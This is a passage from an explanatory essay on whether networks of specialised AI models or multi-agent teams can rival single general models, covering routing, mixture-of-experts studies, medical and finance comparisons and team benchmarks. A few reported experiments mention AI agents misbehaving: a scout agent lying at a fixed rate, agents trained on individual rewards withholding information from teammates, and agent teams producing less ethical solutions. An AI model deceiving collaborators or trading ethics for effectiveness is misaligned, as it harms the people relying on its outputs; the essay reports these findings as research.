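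One common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually find in people. Part of this reflects progress, because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests remained positive. A model that was good at arithmetic for its date tended to be good at science for its date too. A severe average trap would produce the opposite pattern, but the models all learned from similar text, which may also make their scores rise and fall together.

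After Krakauer removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. School arithmetic and graduate science had a correlation of −0.80, while competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated at +0.59. He takes this as a sign that specialisation underlies the models' apparent generality, and compares them to Minsky's society of mind.

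Arithmetic explains most of the negative average. All five tests contribute almost equally to the common factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on others. If *n* remainders vary equally and always sum to zero, their average correlation is −1/(*n* − 1), which for five tests is −0.25. We should therefore expect a value close to Krakauer's −0.24 even if no ability ever came at the expense of another.

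The calculation doesn't determine which pairs stay together, so the split between difficult reasoning and routine execution may be real. The split is in relative strengths, so a model with a comparatively weak arithmetic score could still beat its predecessor on all five tests. When Krakauer compared his results with randomly shuffled data, only the common factor was stronger than chance would produce.

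He also reports that the common factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers choosing different designs and specialities. With samples this small, one unusual model can change the result a lot. Scores were also approaching the maximum on some tests, so chance accounted for more of the variation, which would weaken the factor even if the models had not specialised.

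### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

Liao and colleagues cite the success of mixtures of experts as support for specialisation. Whether it supports specialists in human domains depends on how these models divide their work. In an ordinary language model, each layer has a block of parameters that processes every token, and the experts take the place of that block. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, describe the calculation, which goes as follows:

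1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*, which by now also reflects the words before it.
2. The router gives every expert a weight, G(*x*)ᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest weights and skips the rest.
4. Each of these experts processes *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their weights: y = Σ G(*x*)ᵢ Eᵢ(*x*).
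5. The result, *y*, goes on to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

If four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and *k* is 2, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other two are not run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 of them per token. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so running it takes much less computation than running an ordinary model of the same size.

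Any division of subjects among the experts develops because it helps the model predict the next token. Developers do not choose which expert learns chemistry, but they usually add a penalty if the router relies too heavily on a few experts.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a division in three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law, and listed the experts with the highest average weights in each. To measure the overlap between two domains, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. A small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, received most of the weight in every domain. Examples suggested that this group handled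 grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts held more of the domain knowledge.

Their method may exaggerate the overlap, because they normally recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question. If the questions all end in similar words, the choices will look similar whatever the subject.

*RouterInterp* (2026) avoids this problem by following tokens from a large collection of text drawn from different sources. It repeats, on a newer model, an earlier test of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, whose experts had shown little preference for particular kinds of text. Some of the newer model's experts strongly preferred one source, but most received tokens from each source about as often as they occurred in the whole collection, or less often. The paper's explanation is that an expert covers a scattered set of very small topics with no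 subject in common that a person would recognise.

Other measurements find more specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines the individual neurons, or small units, within each expert. It compares each domain's share of an expert's specialised neurons with that domain's overall share. In every layer examined, every domain exceeded its overall share in some experts. But if a domain accounts for 10% of specialised neurons overall and 20% in one expert, its share there is doubled, yet 80% of that expert's specialised neurons still belong to other domains.

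*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a true domain expert receives mainly text from its domain and also pushes the model's output towards that domain's vocabulary. By that standard, a typical expert falls far short of specialising in a field such as chemistry or law. The success of these models shows that using a fraction of the parameters for each token is efficient. But developers let training determine how the experts divided the work, and the division mostly did not follow human professions. The design therefore gives little support to the idea that professions are a good way to divide a machine's knowledge.

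### Specialised systems in practice

IBM's Watson is an early example of how a system that succeeds in one domain can struggle in another. IBM built it to answer questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where in 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful players. Watson was an assembly of narrow parts, combining more than a hundred techniques for interpreting clues, searching text and scoring possible answers. IBM then adapted it to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, but shelved it after pilot tests. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from a related product. IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022.

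The quiz had supplied thousands of old clues with known answers, which IBM's engineers could use to tune the system. Specialising in cancer care did not provide comparable data, because records were incomplete, there were relatively few suitable cases, and doctors often disagree about the best treatment.

Language models later allowed a more direct comparison between specialists and general models. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives. Within months, other researchers compared it with OpenAI's general model GPT-4. On questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial contracts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so its higher score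 may reflect greater size more than general training.

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found a similar result in medicine that year. Without any medical fine-tuning, they raised GPT-4's score on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 90.2%. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Nori's team showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers, asked it to reason step by step, and took a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders. Running the model several times per question takes more computing power than running it once.

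More recent comparisons are less one-sided. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) tested MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open Gemma models, on a range of psychiatric tasks. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 80.4% of DeepSeek-R1, two much larger general models. It did well on multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge (87.4%), but trailed the best general models, which scored about 96%, on management plans (81.7%) and linked series of questions (87.7%). Specialised training seems to have made up for MedGemma's smaller size more in recalling facts than in open-ended reasoning.

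*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the type of medical image they had trained on, but that general models with some extra training were a practical alternative on rarer types. A network can send each image to the matching specialist, but someone still has to build one for every type. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) concludes more generally that there is no firm evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in everyday practice.

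The largest recent study favours a specialised product. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The general models could search the web. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence while working. A total of 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialities, without knowing which system had written each answer.

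The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Many comparisons were ties, and OpenEvidence won only 38% of its direct comparisons with Claude. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily they could be checked.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although Feng and colleagues were not affiliated with the company and fixed their analysis in advance. Doctors may tend to ask OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well. On questions from HealthBench, an independent test, its accuracy lead shrank to 14.1 points. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors who received the survey completed it. Length also affected the results, because doctors generally preferred longer answers and GPT-5.5's answer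 was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result, in which general models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Its questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and 12 doctors from one institution scored each answer separately, with no known matching of questions to their specialities. In both studies, the systems did better on questions that came from their own side's users. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites another evaluation, in which systems of medical agents were only modestly more accurate than plain language models but used over ten times as many tokens in some settings.

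None of this evidence isolates the effect of specialised training. Feng and colleagues compared finished products, and they attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users. Developers can probably build the competent specialists that the network requires for well-documented fields, but the cheapest way may be to customise the general model that those specialists were meant to replace.

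### The case for small models in agents

Small specialised models could also make agents cheaper to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) points out that most agents send every request to one large general model, even though many requests are simple. For example, an agent that handles invoices may extract the same five fields thousands of times a day, and a small model trained for that step could do it at much lower cost. The paper outlines a procedure for moving existing agents from large models to small ones.

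The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) supports this view. It argues that the main delay in agentic systems often comes from coordinating steps and moving data, so a model with wide knowledge of the world adds little. It recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for difficult cases, such as long chains of reasoning or decisions where safety matters.

As with Tomašev and colleagues' argument from cost, this is most convincing for routine work. A system meant to cover all human knowledge will also receive many unusual requests, which still go to a large model. Small models are also at a disadvantage with obscure facts unless they can look them up, because Li found that recall of such facts depends on a model's total size. A popular general model can also be cheaper per request, because thousands of customers share it and keep its hardware busy, whereas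 a specialist in maritime insurance may sit idle for most of the day. The system also has to detect when a request is harder than it looks, which may take more knowledge than the small model has.

### Whether a collection of experts would count as intelligent

Some critics would not call a network of specialists intelligent even if it answered every question correctly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A calculator is capable because it contains efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't notice a resemblance between two methods or adapt one to a new purpose. They argue that a gifted mathematician is nothing like a large collection of calculators. To them, intelligence means doing "more with less", or explaining many things with a few ideas. Their example is the inverse-square law, by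 which an effect weakens with the square of the distance from its source. A physicist who understands it for gravity can reuse it for light, sound and electric charge.

They doubt that current language models meet this standard either, so their definition doesn't favour a general model over a network. It does identify something a network could lack. If the specialists in gravity and acoustics learn the inverse-square law separately, the network may never link the two as the same law.

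Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that this standard would disqualify most human thought. He draws on research into expertise. Surgeons who master one procedure gain little skill in closely related ones. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. When a new tax law replaced an old one, experienced accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did.

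According to Kilov, experts look flexible because they have met so many situations that few are new to them, which he describes as doing "more with more". He argues that if we call such people intelligent, we should also call an "archipelago of experts" intelligent, meaning a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles and only weak connections between them.

Kilov's evidence is a good reason not to demand elegant general principles from every intelligent system. But it doesn't show that a network of specialised systems would be general, because his examples leave out the ordinary competence that human experts share. A neurologist can recognise that a heart patient needs a cardiologist and, given several years, could retrain as one. If expertise makes it harder to adapt to a new rule, as his example of the accountants suggests, a network made up entirely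 of experts may adapt slowly when the rules change.

One of his examples is a 1980 study in which the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody mentioned that the story might help. In another, everyone who received that hint found it. The participants who failed had the knowledge they needed but didn't see that it applied. In a network, a system specialised in military history might contain the fortress story while one specialised in oncology received the tumour problem, and nothing would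 prompt either to contact the other.

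## How specialists are joined and what is lost between them

A network has to bring its pieces of knowledge together before it can connect them. In the dispute over the drug's salt, that takes six steps, and each of them can fail:

1. The orchestrator describes the task. It may ask whether the new salt works better, when the legal test is whether choosing it was obvious.
2. A router or the orchestrator picks a specialist. It may pick the wrong one, or miss that the question needs two.
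3. The orchestrator passes on the context. It may leave out the date of the patent application.
4. The specialist returns a result. It may omit a reservation, for example that the chemistry holds for only one solvent.
5. Another component checks the result. If that component is the patent-law specialist, it cannot tell whether the chemistry is right.
6. The orchestrator combines the results. It may blend a correct answer with a wrong one, or drop the correct one while writing the summary.

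Developers have three main ways of joining specialists. A router sends the whole question to one specialist and returns its answer, which avoids most of these steps but can't produce an answer that draws on two fields. An orchestrator with workers goes through all six steps, and any information shared between workers has to pass through the orchestrator. Peers in a shared workspace, such as a forum or a common set of files, exchange messages directly. The chemistry specialist can then get the missing date from the legal specialist, but no member is responsible for the answer as a whole.

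### Choosing the specialist

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods, using the results of 33 language models on 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Always the best single model | 68.0 |
| By the best router tested | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, picked with hindsight | 73.1 |
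| The best model for each question, picked with hindsight | 91.6 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to a network of specialists, because it shows the score a router could reach by matching each subject to the model that handles it best. The best router came within about a point of that score, so routers seem to recognise subjects fairly well. But in this pool, even perfect matching by subject adds only five points to the best single model's score. Good matching would add more among specialists that failed outside their own domains.

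Some of the large gap between the last two rows may be due to luck. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) points out that the earliest estimates of a perfect router's score did not correct for chance. If 33 models guessed at a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.99% of the time, and a router choosing with hindsight would be scored as correct.

Better training has done little to close the gap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that most reached about the same accuracy. A simple method that picks the model that did best on similar past questions was competitive with elaborate ones. More training data, larger networks for reading the question and further fine-tuning added 1.24 percentage points on average. The paper attributes the plateau to routers having to predict which model will succeed before any of them has tried, when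 the wording of a question often doesn't reveal what makes it hard. It suggests letting models start on the question and routing based on their partial answers or confidence. That would mean running several models for every question.

Routers can also learn to ignore specialists in rare subjects. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers that chose among models of different sizes. The smallest model was the right choice for 79% of the test questions, and the routers learned to send it almost every question, which made them look 79% accurate. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, such a router scored 39%, while choosing the right model each time would have scored about 83%. The imbalance would be much worse in a network with 1,000 specialists. If one question in 10,000 concerns maritime insurance, a router that never picks the maritime specialist loses only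 0.01 percentage points of routing accuracy.

### Why a message can't improve on its source

Once the orchestrator has found the right specialist, it has to write to it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to teams of agents. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that one agent has in front of it, and *M* a message written from *C*. Then

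I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In plain words, a summary can't tell the reader more about the answer than the material it summarises.

The proof is that an agent holding *C* can write the message *M* itself and then do what the recipient would have done with it. Its best strategy is therefore at least as good as the recipient's.

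Suppose choosing the salt became obvious when a certain article appeared, and half of all such patent applications came before the article. A chemist who knows the application's date can tell whether the choice was obvious at the time. Without the date, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the best guess is wrong half the time. Further reasoning can't remove that uncertainty, however good the chemistry, so the chemist has to notice that the date is missing and go back to ask for it.

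However, the theorem applies to a perfect reader, and language models often overlook facts in long documents. Tran and Kiela themselves note that a short message without the distractions may be more useful to a real model than the full file. The theorem compares the message with the full context, not with the part an agent actually uses.

The theorem also assumes that one agent starts with all the information. In a network, the chemistry specialist's reply contains knowledge from its own parameters that the orchestrator never had. Here the inequality shows only that a single agent that had both sets of knowledge and used them perfectly would do at least as well. Such an agent would be a general model. The theorem therefore shows that joining specialists can lose information, but not that a better alternative exists.

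### One agent against a team

Tran and Kiela of Stanford University measured this loss with four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of several facts. A question might ask, for example, where the founder of a certain company was born. From MuSiQue they kept only questions with four links in the chain.

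They compared one agent with five kinds of team:

- In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In a subtask team, workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- In a team with roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
- In a debate, two agents answer independently and then criticise each other.
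- In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The single agent and the team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces as it reasons before answering. The limits ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens per question. At 100 tokens the teams mostly did better, but the models barely reasoned with so few tokens. At 1,000 tokens, averaged over all models and both benchmarks, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly. The best team, debate, answered 38.8% correctly, and the worst, the ensemble, 33.3%.

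At 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6%, and the three designs that give every worker the full question had almost caught up, at 42.0% to 42.3%. The two designs that divide the question scored lower, at 38.7% for the sequential team and 39.9% for the subtask team. A network of specialists has to divide a question when no member can answer all of it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent at some budgets, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela nevertheless count the single agent as the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget above the lowest.

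They also read the reasoning to see where answers went wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent got 124 questions right that the sequential team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but more often led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72.

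Tran and Kiela tested the exception their theory allows by damaging the context before a Qwen3 model read it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better, and replacing tokens with a blank symbol gave a similar result. The team had no such advantage when the researchers deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Irrelevant but similar material is the usual problem with real documents, so this exception may not help networks much.

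The study tested only teams whose workers were all the same model, so no worker had knowledge that the single agent lacked. The agents also had no tools. The results therefore show what is lost by dividing a question when doing so adds no knowledge. In a real network, the specialists' extra knowledge would have to make up for that loss.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave their agents tools and longer tasks. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five architectures. One architecture was a single agent, and the other four were teams. Team members worked independently while software joined their outputs, reported to an orchestrator (centralised), debated as peers (decentralised), or both reported to an orchestrator and debated (hybrid).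 Total computation was matched across architectures, so each team member had less of it than a single agent did.

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
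| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (system administration) | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On average across all results, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified results are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

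The financial tasks divide naturally into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second goes through company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. PlanCraft tasks are poorly suited to this. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up budget that the agents needed for planning.

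The patent dispute is somewhere between these cases. The search of old journals can be divided up like the financial work, but the legal and chemical steps have to be done one after another.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If this is right, better models will gradually remove the reason for building teams. The evidence for the threshold is weak, though. It comes from a formula fitted to results from only six benchmarks, and the term that makes extra agents less useful as the single agent's score rises was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for that small number. On WorkBench, the single agent scored 62.9%, above the threshold, but a decentralised team still did better.

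The study used records of the runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It reports this as an error amplification factor, which was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, so the factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The software that joined the independent teams' outputs didn't compare them or take a vote, so no component could catch a mistake.

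An orchestrator that checks results appears to help. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because a second reader can recover what the first overlooked if the information is still there. Coordination failures, such as a misread message or two agents taking the same job, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

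On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator outperformed those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator in all three companies' model families. This is some evidence against Drexler's proposal that large general models should direct smaller specialists. However, the weak workers were small general models, and none of the 260 configurations included a model trained for a single field. A small specialist might do better within its own domain.

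### When only one member knows

A network has to be able to use information that only one of its members has. Teams of language models are bad at this. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams left to organise themselves did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when they had been told which member was the expert. The agents compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. One advantage of averaging opinions this way is that a single malicious member can't easily mislead the team.

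In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised the hidden profile task, a test of the same weakness in people. Suppose four people are choosing between two houses. All four know that the first house is cheaper and has bigger rooms, but only one knows that its foundations are sinking. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so they often buy the first house. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) adapted the test into a nine-task benchmark for language models.

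Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a larger test, with 400 trials for each model. Four copies of a model chose between two options in a decision about hiring, investment or property. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents were decisive for the right one. The agents discussed the choice and voted, and a trial succeeded if a majority chose the right option. Most models succeeded in 17% to 36% of trials, while voting by coin toss would succeed in 31%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85%. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

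This is the most direct test of the network idea so far, because the network is supposed to answer questions that no member could answer alone. The group had all the facts, and the single agent's near-perfect score shows that the models could reason from them correctly, so the failure must lie in how the agents exchanged and weighed them. Either the agent with the decisive fact didn't mention or press it, or the others gave it too little weight.

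The test leaves out some things that could help a network. The agents were peers, with no orchestrator to collect all their facts and decide alone, which would have turned the task into the easy version. Anthropic observes that agents already work well together when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply. But an orchestrator could collect everything in this test only because each agent's facts fit in a message. A chemistry specialist can't send everything stored in its parameters, so the orchestrator has to request the right information. A specialist might also argue more firmly than one of four identical copies, because it would have reason to think it knew more than the others.

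In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) say that nobody knows why Mythos 5 did so much better than the rest. They also found that when they blended the answers of several models, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

Agents that defer more readily to a single member would do better at hidden profiles, but they would be easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route was faster, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. An orchestrator has the same difficulty when a specialist reports something it can't check. It will pass on errors if it always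 trusts the specialist, but it can't simply follow the majority, because the specialist may be the only member that knows the answer.

AI agents that share a workspace as peers have problems that engineers know from networks of ordinary computers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists several, including conflicting changes to the same data and slow agents that hold up the rest. When Anthropic had groups of agents write a computer game together, agents running older models often made conflicting contributions and abandoned them. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted.

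Some evidence does favour teams. Anthropic found that, in a simulated consultancy and software company where each agent had a role, teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### Training agents to work together

The models in all these experiments learned to answer questions alone, so their poor teamwork may simply reflect a lack of practice. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four agents as a team. Each agent received a number between 1 and 99, and the team had to return all four in order. Sorting numbers is easy, so success depended almost entirely on exchanging them. The agents were copies of a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) and could send messages at any time. They had no leader and no fixed roles.

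Jha and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Several teams attempted each problem, and every member of a team received the same reward. After 200 rounds of training, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for models that learned by imitating successful teams. Most of the teams trained by reinforcement settled on an efficient routine in which each agent announced its number to everyone once, before reading the others' messages.

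The routine also worked in larger teams, up to a point. With eight agents, the trained teams succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitators, and they kept an advantage with twelve. With sixteen, every method struggled. Jha and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. If each transfer of a fact succeeds with probability *q*, an agent that needs facts from *N* − 1 others gets them all with probability

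*q*^(*N* − 1).

When *q* is 0.976, an agent collects everything 93% of the time in a team of four, 84% in a team of eight and 69% in a team of sixteen. Keeping the figure at 93% with sixteen agents would require *q* to rise to 0.995, which means cutting the rate of failed transfers to about a fifth of its original level. A team's chances are somewhat better than a single agent's because any of its members might collect the full set, but longer message histories also make each transfer harder.

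The reward mattered as much as the practice. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so the agents learned to wait for their teammates to send first, and many never sent anything. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones in a second task, a maze search that any agent could finish alone. The same problem could arise in the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which the agents belong to different companies. A company that earns money only from its own specialist's answers has little reason to let that specialist share a fact that improves a competitor's answers, unless the network pays for the contribution.

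Training specialists together also removes some of the appeal of keeping them separate. The copies in this experiment shared all their parameters and learned the routine jointly, whereas a hospital and a law firm would build their specialists apart and might replace one without retraining the other. Jha and colleagues tested only small models on two simple tasks, with one training run per condition, so it remains unclear whether different models could learn such a routine and still use it with models they weren't trained with.

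The limit at sixteen agents may matter less than it seems for a network that covers a thousand fields. *N* in the formula is the number of members whose facts an answer requires, and the patent dispute requires two. The network would rarely need all its specialists at once, if the router or orchestrator can tell which ones it needs.

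## What is gained by adding more agents

A developer can put many agents on a question even if it needs only two specialists. In the patent dispute, one copy of the chemistry specialist might need a month to read all the old journals, and a hundred copies would give the same answer sooner. If the hearing is tomorrow, the hundred copies read more by then and give a better answer than one copy. And if the case depends on connecting remarks in two journals that a single reader would never have connected, the group reaches a result that no single agent would.

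Only the last of these gains changes what AI can do, because the other two use more hardware to finish sooner. Speed and capability are easy to confuse, since a faster group of agents can look more capable when there is a deadline.

### The same result sooner

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, sets a ceiling on how much faster a group can work. If *N* workers can divide a share *p* of a job among themselves, and one worker has to do the rest alone, the group is

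1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast as one worker. Suppose reading journals makes up 95% of the work on the patent, and one agent has to frame the question and write the opinion. A hundred agents then finish about 17 times as fast as one. No number of agents can finish more than 20 times as fast, because the last 5% takes as long as before.

The law holds only if dividing the work adds no extra work or delay, but workers duplicate each other's efforts, wait for one another and spend time on messages. Economists often describe the combined speed of *N* workers as *N*^λ, where λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, speed rises in proportion to the number of workers. If λ is 0.6, 100 agents work 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast as one. They also use about six times as much computing in total, since 100 agents each work for a sixteenth of the time.

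The table compares the two rules. The last column is for groups that make independent attempts and keep the best.

| Agents | Speed, Amdahl's law (*p* = 0.95) | Speed, λ = 0.5 | Speed, λ = 0.6 | Speed, λ = 0.7 | Best attempt, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 63 | 126 | 3.2 |
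| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 3.9 |

Amdahl's law and a λ of 0.6 give almost the same speed at 100 agents but differ by a factor of more than twelve at 10,000. A λ measured on small groups can therefore be badly wrong for large ones if part of the job has to be done in sequence. Some problems may not allow a parallel shortcut even in principle.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers this close to economists' estimates for human teams, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The same article describes the multi-agent results in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller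 groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly saved time in that test.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, giving each a job description. All of them can message each other and share files. With eight hires, the model's score on a set of very hard mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. But across the paper's benchmarks, a single agent that thought for as many tokens as the whole company achieved about four fifths of the average gain. The researchers calculated that the company reached similar scores about three times as fast. If all nine agents took part, that speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.5, because 9^0.5 is 3.

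The training seems to have mattered. When Zarov and colleagues put two models without it into the same company structure, each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Even the trained company did not help with coding.

### A better result in the same time

The simplest way to use more agents before a deadline is best-of-N. If scores on a task follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best of *N* independent attempts is roughly

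μ + σ√(2 ln *N*).

The formula somewhat overestimates the best score unless *N* is very large. For 100 attempts it gives 3.0 standard deviations above the average, while the exact figure is 2.5. On a task where attempts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 attempts scores about 65, the best of 100 about 75 and the best of 10,000 about 89. Each tenfold increase in attempts takes ten times as much computing as the last and adds fewer points.

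Best-of-N also depends on how well its checker can judge the answers. A program can measure how fast software runs or confirm a formal proof, but no program can reliably tell which of 100 legal opinions a court would accept.

Cooperating agents can combine parts of their work instead of discarding all but one attempt. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested this at Microsoft Research with up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and no orchestrator. Each agent read what the others had done, announced which piece of work it would take, wrote and tested the code, and merged it into a shared version of the program. It then looked for another piece.

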